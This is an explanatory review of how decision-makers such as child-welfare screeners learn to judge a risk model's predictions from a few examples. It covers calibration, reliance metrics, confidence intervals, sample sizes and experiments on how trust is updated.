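# Learning a model's behaviour from a few examples, and how familiarisation affects trust in risk predictions

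## What does it mean to learn a model's behaviour, and how is it measured?

Public agencies, courts, lenders and hospitals use statistical models to estimate how likely a bad outcome is for a particular person. Often a caseworker, judge, loan officer or doctor still makes the decision, considering the estimate alongside other information. They need to know when to believe the estimate. One common way to teach them this is a familiarisation session, or onboarding, in which they briefly see or practise with the model's predictions before using it in real cases.

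A screener on a child-welfare hotline reads referrals, which are reports that a child may be at risk, and decides which ones an investigator should follow up. On her first morning with a new model, her supervisor gives her ten past referrals, each with the model's score. A past case shown with the model's prediction is a worked example. It may also include an explanation of the score, or the true outcome. If the supervisor tells her after each case whether the prediction was right, she is getting outcome feedback. By the tenth case she has begun to form a mental model, a set of beliefs about what the model does and where it fails. When a live referral then arrives with a predicted risk of 20%, she has to judge how far to believe that prediction.

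### From a risk to a decision

A risk prediction is a model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is for a person or case, expressed as a probability or as a score on another scale. A risk of 20% means that about 20 of every 100 cases with that score should have the bad outcome.

To get from a number to a decision, the agency needs a threshold above which it acts. The threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Write p for the risk, M for the cost of missing a child in danger and F for the cost of a needless investigation. Investigating is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

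p > F / (F + M)

An agency that considers a miss three times as bad as a needless investigation should therefore investigate every referral with a predicted risk above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, which excludes the eleventh referral because its risk is just below that threshold.

Suppose the screener closes the case and the child comes to harm. This does not refute the 20% prediction, because one in five such cases should end in harm. A good outcome would not have confirmed it either. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) compares this to a coin toss, where everyone knows that the "risk" of tails is 50% but nobody can predict the next result. The paper adds that a 50% risk of attempted murder within the week would still justify precautions. Testing a risk prediction requires a large group of cases. If 45 out of 100 referrals with a score of 20% ended in harm,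 the model would be underestimating the danger, since chance alone would seldom push the count above 28.

It is harder to tell whether the child had a "true" risk of 20%. *On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who gave her own risk of breast cancer as 87%. The figure seems to have come from a testing company's website, which gave "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. It was a frequency in a group, but she read it as a fact about herself. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) makes the stronger point that nobody can tell from outcomes alone whether each person had a probability such as 20% or every case was settled in advance. So the screener can find out whether the model's scores match what happens to groups of children, but not whether 20% was correct for this child.

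Experimenters judge a risk prediction right or wrong by converting the probability into a yes-or-no call at a threshold and comparing that call with what happened. Even perfect probabilities produce wrong calls at a predictable rate. With a threshold of 25%, a case with a 20% risk goes uninvestigated, and that call is wrong one time in five. A case with a 30% risk is investigated, and that call is wrong seven times in ten. Some of a model's errors are therefore due to chance, and training would not help a person spot them.

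### What there is to learn

The screener could learn different kinds of things from her ten cases. She could learn the model's overall accuracy, which is a single number. She could also get a sense of what the model will output on a new case. Researchers call this forward prediction and test it by hiding the score and asking people to guess it. She might also learn to predict whether the model will be right or wrong on a new case, which is called error prediction.

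Being good at one of these does not make a person good at the others. A screener who notices that earlier referrals raise the score can forecast scores well. But if all the earlier referrals about a family came from one hostile neighbour, she has to know something about families and neighbours to see that the score is misleading, and practice at forecasting scores will not teach her that.

Error prediction is easy to measure badly. If a model is right 80% of the time, a person who predicts "right" for every case is correct 80% of the time, even though she has learned only the model's overall accuracy.

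The most teachable errors fall into a failure pattern, a describable kind of case on which the model is often wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two quantities for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = model's errors that fit the pattern / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong predictions within the pattern / right predictions within the pattern

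Suppose a model is wrong on 40 of 200 referrals, and 24 of the 200 concern families who have just moved to the county. If the model is wrong on 12 of those 24, the pattern has a coverage of 30% (12 of the 40 errors) and an error ratio of 1 (12 errors to 12 correct predictions). Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, or one error in every three cases, though they note that in medicine a much lower ratio may deserve a warning. They also argue that such teaching should be tested by how well people predict the model's errors, because they found a benefit on that measure where the joint accuracy of person and model had shown none.

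### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on the model. Reliance is whether the person accepts the model's prediction or overrides it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong predictions, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form, both validated by McGrath and colleagues in 2025. Scores on both changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. The review adds that a score alone cannot establish good judgement, since high trust is appropriate only if the system is trustworthy.

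Researchers can also ask people to rate each prediction separately. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users rated 15 predictions about skin lesions for trust, trustworthiness and perceived accuracy. The three ratings correlated at between .87 and .93, so these participants' trust in a prediction closely tracked how accurate they thought it was. That is convenient for researchers, because they can check people's accuracy estimates against the truth.

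Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used bets instead. Their participants judged whether a simulated question-answering system was correct, then bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement. They chose bets over ratings because what people report and what they do can differ, and because having money at stake makes online workers think. They used the size of the bet to measure trust, and the share of bets won to measure skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bet size is a slightly loose measure of trust, because a participant who feels certain that the system is wrong will also bet the full 10 cents.

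For reliance the simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of predictions that a person goes along with. It has an obvious flaw: someone who agrees with the model already has nothing to accept. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count only the cases where the person's own judgement differs from the model's:

reliance level = probability (final decision = model's prediction, given that the person's own judgement ≠ model's prediction)

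Trust and reliance are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's stated willingness to rely on a system and how often they followed its advice. Stated willingness accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so most of that variation would not show up in a questionnaire.

### Hit rates, false alarms and calibration

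An acceptance rate lumps good acceptances together with bad ones. Two separate rates pull them apart:

hit rate = right predictions accepted / all right predictions

false alarm rate = wrong predictions accepted / all wrong predictions

Under-reliance is whatever the hit rate lacks of 100%, and over-reliance is the false alarm rate itself. A person has discrimination, the ability to tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, to the extent that the first rate exceeds the second. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise, turns the pair into two further numbers. Here z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve:

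d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means a person is generally reluctant to accept the model's advice, whatever its quality, and a negative c means they are generally ready to accept it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this scheme to ten existing datasets, with 1,229 people and over 41,000 judgements on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting fake videos. Only one dataset, on rearrest among offenders in Pennsylvania, involves risk predictions about future conduct, and its model was right in 67% of cases. Across all ten datasets, people and the model disagreed about a third of the time. In these disagreements, people switched to the model's answer in 34% of cases when it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases when it was wrong.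 These results correspond to a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. This rough calculation from pooled averages agrees with the team's conclusion that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and also take too little advice.

If people state a probability that each prediction is right, researchers can ask a different question: do the stated probabilities match the facts? They sort the judgements into bins (all those near 60%, all those near 90%, and so on) and compare each bin's average stated probability with the share of predictions in it that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

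ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |stated_b − actual_b|

where n_b is the number of judgements in bin b and N the total. If a user rates ten predictions at 90% and ten at 60%, and six in each group prove right, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

A user can have a low ECE and still be unable to discriminate between a model's right and wrong predictions. For example, a user who says "80%" about every prediction of a model that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero but gives right and wrong predictions the same rating. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about models' own confidence, which can be well calibrated on average yet the same for right and wrong predictions. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting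 half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people and a language model's internal confidence distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People who read the model's explanations of its answers reached an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the internal confidence, which they could not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, so the figures are dated, but they show that information separating right answers from wrong ones can exist inside a system without reaching its users.

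### Two users with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a model makes 20 yes-or-no predictions and gets 16 right. Anna and Ben each accept 16 of the 20 predictions. Anna accepts the 16 right ones, while Ben accepts 12 of the right ones and all four wrong ones.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 16) | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 4) | 0 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
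| Hit rate | 100% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 100% |
| Correct final answers (of 20) | 20 | 12 |

Both acceptance rates equal the model's accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at those rates would conclude that both users rely on the model appropriately. Yet Ben ends up with 12 correct answers, when he would have had 16 by accepting every prediction. Even accepting 16 predictions at random would be expected to give him 13 or 14. Calibrated trust has to match the model's reliability both on average and from case to case, and Ben's matches only on average. His false alarm rate is also based on only four cases, so changing his mind about one of them would shift it by 25 percentage points. This problem is worse with more accurate models, because they make fewer errors on which to measure a user's discrimination.

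An overall score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way with real data. When advice is mostly right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

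*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by reporting two rates. Participants worked on visual puzzles with a model that was right on six out of ten. Those who also saw an explanation from a language model agreed with 84.2% of the model's correct answers, but when the model was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 16.2% of the time. Their average trust rating was 3.95 out of 5. With 20 people in each group, the differences between forms of support were not statistically significant. On logic questions, the group with the highest trust rating (4.45) also corrected the model's wrong answers most often (47.5% of the time), so high trust sometimes accompanies good judgement.

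### What counts as appropriate reliance

Most researchers in this field say that they want appropriate reliance. They do not agree on what it is. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured it through behaviour. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the model's advice. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, which also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice and counts only certain disagreements. Two took a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence did good or harm. The same sequence of events gets a different name under each:

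| Person's first judgement | Model's advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
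| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

A person who corrects a mistake by taking good advice counts as relying appropriately in one study and as "over-relying", though beneficially, in another. The third row, where the model confirms a wrong answer the person had already given, matters more for comparing results. This case counts as over-reliance on the traditional view but is left out of the calculation on the appropriateness view. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance inconsistently, since the formula in their appendix counts only people who abandoned a correct answer.

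The appropriateness view has its own pair of measures, from Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them as follows:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer / cases where the person began wrong and the model was right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person began right and the model was wrong

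In a yes-or-no task, these are the hit rate and 100% minus the false alarm rate, both calculated only on disagreements. Berger and colleagues' figures of 34% and 80% are the same quantities under other names. Both require a first judgement made without the model, which 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected. A screener whose software shows the score next to the referral never makes such a judgement, so her agency could not compute either number from its records.

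Guo and colleagues object that the traditional and appropriateness views both measure reliance by how each case turned out. If the screener accepts a prediction that had every sign of being right, and it proves wrong, she has over-relied by definition, even though she chose well. This will happen constantly with risk predictions, for the same reasons that apply to the 20% referral. Guo and colleagues propose comparing her with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and calling it over-reliance only if she follows the model more often than that person would. They divide any remaining shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases, as Ben does. This method is more work for the researcher, who has to determine what an ideal reasoner could have concluded from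 the same evidence.

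## How many examples would a perfect reasoner need?

In the simplest kind of session, the supervisor draws past cases at random and shows each one with the model's prediction and the true outcome. An ideal reasoner forgets nothing, counts correctly and concludes exactly what the cases support. Any uncertainty left at the end comes from the small number of cases, so a real screener with the same cases and no other knowledge cannot reliably do better.

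### Overall accuracy

Suppose the session has 15 cases and the model is right on 12 of them, or 80%. The textbook margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 15), or about 20 percentage points, which puts the model's accuracy between 60% and slightly more than 100%, which is impossible. The formula fails because it uses the random variation of an 80% accurate model at both ends of the range, although results vary less from sample to sample for a 95% accurate model and more for a 60% accurate one.

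The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, corrects this. It keeps every possible accuracy p that could plausibly have produced the observed share s in n cases, given the variation that goes with that p:

|s − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, with the solutions:

p = [s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

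For s = 0.8 and n = 15 this is (0.928 ± 0.240) / 1.256, an interval from about 55% to 93%. Each end is 1.96 standard errors from 80%. A 55% model has a standard error of 12.8 points over 15 cases, and 1.96 times that is 25 points. A 93% model has a standard error of 6.6 points, and 1.96 times that is 13 points.

NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, notes that the method works for almost any sample size and proportion. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated language model evaluations where they knew the true accuracy. The textbook intervals were too narrow for small samples, and even with 100 cases the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals performed well, as did those from the Bayesian method described below. For 12 right out of 15, the Bayesian method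 gives an interval of 54% to 93%.

How many cases would it take to tell a 90% model from an 80% one? The reasoner needs a cut-off for the observed accuracy. To avoid mistaking an 80% model for a better one, she sets it 1.96 standard errors above 80%, where one standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2)/√n, or 0.4/√n. She also wants a true 90% model to pass the cut-off 80% of the time, a requirement that statisticians call 80% power. For that, 90% must lie 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, and the standard error of a 90% model is 0.3/√n. The two distances have to fit into the gap of 10 points:

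0.10 = (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.3) / √n

So √n is about 10.36 and n is about 107. This is the two-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, which also gives an optional correction that would add 10 cases. If the reasoner assumed 90% accuracy and wanted to detect a drop to 80%, she would need 86 cases. Comparing two unfamiliar models, one 90% accurate and the other 80%, takes about 199 cases of each, because both accuracies are uncertain.

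Fifteen cases are far from enough to distinguish a model that is 80% accurate from one that is 90% accurate. The 80% model gets exactly 12 of them right 25% of the time, and the 90% model does so 13% of the time, so a score of 12 is only about twice as likely with the weaker model.

### Errors that have not appeared yet

A session in which the model makes no mistakes is harder to interpret. The textbook formula fails because it gives a margin of error of zero for ten right out of ten. A model that errs on 10% of cases still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting ten random cases right. The reasoner needs 29 cases to bring the chance of such a model making no mistakes below 5%, since 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%.

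The same calculation can run backwards, from a flawless session to the highest error rate that it leaves plausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. It somewhat overstates the limit for smaller samples. After ten flawless cases, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

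*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule also applies within subgroups. Suppose a session of 30 cases contains no errors, and six involve infants. The upper limit on the error rate is 9.5% overall but 39% for infants, because only six cases provide direct evidence about them.

However, an upper limit is a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty instead. For example, a supervisor who entered the 26% limit as the model's error rate would treat the model as 74% accurate and rank it below a screener who is right 80% of the time. If the supervisor had considered every accuracy equally likely beforehand,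 the average estimate of its accuracy after ten flawless cases would be 92%.

### Failures confined to one kind of case

The same arithmetic applies to a failure pattern. If the pattern accounts for 5% of referrals, a session of 15 random cases has a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of including no examples of it. The table gives the chance of missing other kinds of case, whether errors, failure patterns or rare outcomes.

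| Share of all cases | Absent from 10 cases | Absent from 15 | Absent from 30 | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 21% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 46% | 21% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 74% | 55% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 86% | 74% | 299 |

Seeing one case from the pattern may not be enough, because the model may get that case right. If the model is wrong on half of these cases, these errors make up 2.5% of all referrals, and 68% of 15-case sessions contain none. A model may also have several weak spots. If it has five, each covering a separate 5% of referrals, only about 3% of sessions would include at least one case from each.

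Even when an error appears, it can be hard to interpret. Suppose each referral is described by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the caller was anonymous or the family had recently moved. A single error then fits 20 one-fact descriptions of when the model fails, and 190 two-fact descriptions. To find out which description is correct, the reasoner needs more cases, including some the model got right and some it got wrong. A teacher who chooses the cases can considerably reduce the number needed.

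### Checking a probability

The screener may also want to check the model's risks, for example in the 20% band, the referrals with scores near 20%. If the true rate of harm there is 20%, the margin of error on the observed rate is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/n). Setting it to 10 points gives:

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.10² = 61.5

She therefore needs 62 cases in that band. If one referral in ten falls there, she needs about 620 referrals in total. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple the number of cases needed in the band, to 246.

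Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, estimated the expected calibration error of five image and text classifiers from small samples of labelled cases, grouping the predictions into ten bands by the classifier's confidence. With 20 random cases and no prior information about the classifier, the estimates were off by 54% of the true value on the easiest dataset and by 900% on the hardest. With 100 cases, they were still off by 25% to 169%.

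Medical statisticians have reached similar conclusions about risk predictions. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* reports a simulation using a model that predicts whether patients with covid-19 will deteriorate in hospital. The simulated outcomes were generated from the model's own probabilities, so its calibration was perfect. Yet across 100 random samples of 100 patients each, the curves comparing predicted with observed risk varied widely, and many made the model look faulty.

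### Starting from a belief

So far the reasoner has started with no opinion about the model, but real users usually have one, perhaps from a vendor's brochure or a colleague. Beta-binomial updating is the standard way to combine such a belief with new cases. It treats the belief as a set of imagined past cases in which the model was right *a* times and wrong *b* times, which is written Beta(*a*, *b*). The average estimate of the model's accuracy is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the larger *a* + *b* is, the more firmly the person holds the belief.

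The method works because belief and evidence have the same mathematical form. Under Beta(a, b), the plausibility of an accuracy p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The chance of seeing a given series of r right and w wrong predictions is pʳ(1 − p)ʷ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the exponents add up:

Beta(a, b) + r right and w wrong → Beta(a + r, b + w)

Suppose the screener expects the model to be right about 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it get seven cases right and three wrong. Her belief is then a Beta(7, 3) distribution. In her session, the model gets four out of ten cases right, so her new belief is Beta(11, 9), and the mean falls from 0.70 to 11/20, or 0.55. This is halfway between her old estimate and the 40% she observed, because the ten imagined cases and the ten real ones carry equal weight. She should still be quite unsure, since the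 central 95% of Beta(11, 9) runs from about a third to three quarters. People tend to revise their beliefs less than this when they see such evidence.

A different starting belief leads to a different conclusion from the same ten cases:

| Starting belief | Average before | Average after 4 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), every accuracy equally plausible | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
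| Beta(70, 30) | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Someone who barely reacts to a bad session may therefore be reasoning correctly rather than being stubborn. If their belief rests on 100 relevant cases, an estimate of 0.67 is correct.

### What lowers the number

Good prior knowledge saves the most examples. If an agency has already tested the model on 200 comparable local referrals and found it right on 160, the screener can start from Beta(160, 40) and has little left to learn about its overall accuracy. But a strong belief that is wrong takes many cases to correct. If the test came from another county and the model is right only 60% of the time in hers, she would need about 200 further cases before her average estimate fell from 80% to 70%. Bowyer and colleagues note that prior information can narrow the interval, but they used a neutral starting belief because people seldom know reliably what the right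 prior is.

The model's own confidence scores can also supply a starting belief. Ji and colleagues gave each category of prediction a prior centred on the classifier's average confidence in it, and gave that prior the weight of only two labelled cases. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the typical error in the estimated accuracies after two labelled cases per category was 30.7 percentage points with a neutral prior and 15.0 with the confidence-based one. After ten cases per category, the errors were 13.3 and 10.9 points. In another test, the average number of labels needed to compare the accuracy of two categories fell from 217.5 to 4.3 on a set of encyclopedia texts, but only from 197.3 to 157.4 on a set of newsgroup posts. The classifier was about 99% accurate on the encyclopedia texts, which made the task unusually easy.

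A risk prediction already contains this kind of information. If the scores are well calibrated, the screener knows without any examples how often the call at each score will be wrong. The sample sizes above apply to checking whether the scores are well calibrated.

Forward prediction takes fewer examples when the model is simple, sometimes very few. Suppose the screener knows that the model flags a referral exactly when one particular item on a 16-item checklist is ticked, but not which item. If each item is ticked independently in half of all referrals, each example has a one-in-two chance of ruling out any given wrong item. After ten examples, the expected number of wrong items remaining is 15/1,024, so she can almost certainly predict whether the model will flag each later referral. She does not need to know the outcomes. Most risk models combine many items with different weights, which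 leaves far more possibilities to rule out.

### What raises the number

A perfect reasoner would need far more examples when the outcome is rare. A margin of error of 10 percentage points, which is useful for a risk of 20%, is useless for a risk of 2%. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, therefore argue for judging the margin relative to the size of the proportion. Estimating a risk to within half its value takes 62 cases if the risk is 20%, but 753 if it is 2%. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and concluded that a validation study needs at least 100 cases with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. If 2% of referrals end in serious harm, a study would need about 5,000 referrals to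 include 100 such cases. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 100 or 200 cases with the outcome, and as many without, can give imprecise estimates of calibration, depending partly on how widely the model's predictions are spread.

Similar cases also provide less information than independent ones. If 15 referrals come from five families, three from each, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the referrals provide as much information about overall accuracy as 7.5 independent cases. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered data like this, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

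If outcomes are missing at random for 60% of cases, the screener can compensate by collecting two and a half times as many cases, so that the 62 cases in the 20% band become 155. But outcomes are often missing for a reason, for instance because nobody investigated the families that the model scored as low risk. Suppose she sees 15 cases, ten have known outcomes, and the model was right on eight of those. Depending on the other five, its accuracy on these 15 cases could be anything from 8/15 (53%) to 13/15 (87%). Collecting more cases with the same share of outcomes missing would not narrow that range.

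Delays in learning outcomes can also bias the examples. If the model predicts harm within two years, a case counts as harm as soon as harm occurs, but it counts as safe only after the full two years. Six months after the first referrals, the only cases with known outcomes are therefore those that ended in harm, so every low-risk prediction among them looks like a mistake.

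## How fast do people learn when told whether the model was right?

People forget cases and misjudge how much to revise an estimate, so they may need more examples than an ideal reasoner would. In most experiments on how fast people learn, participants find out the outcome within seconds of each guess. Few agencies could give feedback that quickly on live cases.

### Learning what a confidence score is worth

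Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn how far to believe a system's confidence scores. They recruited 200 people online and gave each 50 trials, which took about nine minutes in total. On each trial, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second. The screen then showed which colour a simulated AI system had picked as the most numerous, and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the system was correct or wrong, and found out immediately whether that judgement was right. Each right judgement earned one cent.

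The dots themselves were useless as evidence, because every colour had the same number. The system counted as correct on half of the trials, so a participant who always answered "correct" would score 50%. Only the confidence score could help, and its meaning differed between four randomly assigned groups:

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
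|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The confidence scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, so an ideal observer who knew the pattern would judge 97% of trials correctly. Participants in the standard group could have come close to that from the first trial by answering "correct" whenever the confidence score was above 50%, but their accuracy over the first ten trials was 62%. They apparently gave the score little weight at first, perhaps because they relied on their own impression of the dots, and part of what they learned was to pay attention to the score.

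People improved mostly by rejecting more of the system's wrong answers. In the standard group, the hit rate rose from 72% to 90%, while the false alarm rate fell from 48% to 18%. By a rough calculation from these group averages, d′ rose from 0.6 to 2.2. The overconfident group accepted 62% of the system's wrong answers at the start and 19% by the end.

The reversed group had to learn that high confidence meant the model was likely to be wrong. Their early accuracy was 42%, worse than guessing, as expected if they believed the scores. Their average accuracy rose to 69%, but 44% of them did not learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they judged more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. This cut-off is approximate, since someone who guessed throughout would have a 13% chance of passing it.

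### How one error changes trust

Li and Steyvers also fitted a mathematical model of the learning itself. Its first part describes how a person turns the system's reported confidence, c, into a perceived probability that the system is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is the person's baseline trust. When the system reports 50% confidence, the last term is zero, so b alone determines v. The number w is the person's sensitivity to the confidence score. With b = 0 and w = 1, the person takes every score at face value. With w = 0 they ignore the scores, and with a negative w they treat high confidence as a reason to trust the system less.

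The second part is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning. It makes a belief change in proportion to how surprising the feedback was. Write g = 1 if the system turned out to be right and g = 0 if it was wrong. The surprise is g − v, and after each trial:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how much each belief changes in response to a given surprise. They can vary between people, and the same person can have different rates for the system's right and wrong answers.

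On average, participants began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. If the system reports 80% confidence, log(0.8/0.2) is 1.39. The right-hand side of the first formula is then 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39, or 1.56, which corresponds to a perceived accuracy of 0.83. If the system is wrong, the surprise is −0.83. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both beliefs, b falls to 0.45 and w to 0.48. The next time the system reports 80%, the perceived accuracy is about 0.75.

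If the system had been right, the perceived accuracy would have risen only from 0.83 to 0.84, because the person expected a right answer anyway. The error also slightly raises her trust in answers with 20% confidence, from 0.41 to 0.45, because a confident mistake is evidence that the scores are less informative than she thought.

Li and Steyvers estimated learning rates ranging from about 0.02 to 0.55. In the overconfident group, baseline trust changed faster after errors (0.46) than after right answers (0.29). Participants in that group began by treating a reported confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right, but by the last trial they treated it as a 13% chance. In the underconfident group, baseline trust changed faster after right answers. The researchers conclude that people learn most from the feedback that is most informative about a particular system. Their learning model matched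 75% of individual decisions, where guessing would match 50%, but they did not compare it with other learning rules.

The estimates also help explain why some people never learned the reversed pattern. Like the learners, they started with a positive w, but theirs ended at almost exactly zero, while the learners' reached −2.15. So they had stopped believing the scores without discovering that they could reverse them. After the system made an error, the learners updated w at a rate of 0.50 and the others at 0.015.

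### Why real cases are harder

A screener's task differs from this one in ways that mostly make learning slower. She has to read a whole referral as well as a score, and any detail in the referral might be why a prediction is wrong. She may wait months to learn the outcome, or never learn it. Even perfect knowledge of the model would not bring her near 97%, because many of the outcomes depend on chance.

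Errors are also rarer in real use. The dots system was wrong on about 25 of 50 trials, whereas a model with 80% accuracy would be wrong on about ten. But a screener knows things about families that could help her spot a mistake, while the participants had no independent way to check the system's answers. The experiment lasted only one session, so it gives no evidence of how much people would remember a week later.

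### Beliefs about overall accuracy

Even when people only have to estimate how often a system is right, they learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people in the United States worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks, with ten trials of each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they thought the assistant was to be right on the next trial.

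To judge whether people changed their estimates enough, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held her starting belief. Before each task they asked what she would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and what she would believe if it were wrong. Beta-binomial updating turns those two replies into a number of imagined past cases, n₀:

n₀ = 1 / (belief if right − belief if wrong) − 1

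Someone who starts at 60%, and says that she would move to 64% after a right answer and 55% after a wrong one, has a gap of 9 points. Her n₀ is about 10, the equivalent of six right answers and four wrong ones. On trial t, the ideal change in her estimate is:

(outcome − ideal estimate so far) / (n₀ + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the assistant's first answer is wrong, her estimate should fall by 0.6/11, or 5.5 points.

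Biswas and colleagues compared these ideal changes with the actual ones and found a slope of 0.52. People moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, so the 60% estimate would fall by a little under 3 points. The benchmark came from each person's own replies, so participants reacted less to the evidence than they had said they would. Many of the replies were incoherent, and the strictest quality check left only 3,430 updates. Looser checks kept up to 6,560 updates and produced slopes between 0.47 and 0.49, though some of these checks assumed a value of n₀ where the replies gave none.

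The average of half the ideal rate combines two very different responses. The same researchers reanalysed the 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback. Among those that did change, the slope was 0.95, close to the ideal. People were more likely to change their belief when the feedback was far from what they had expected. The researchers had to select the trials on which people changed their belief to calculate this slope, so it does not show that people reason almost perfectly once they pay attention.

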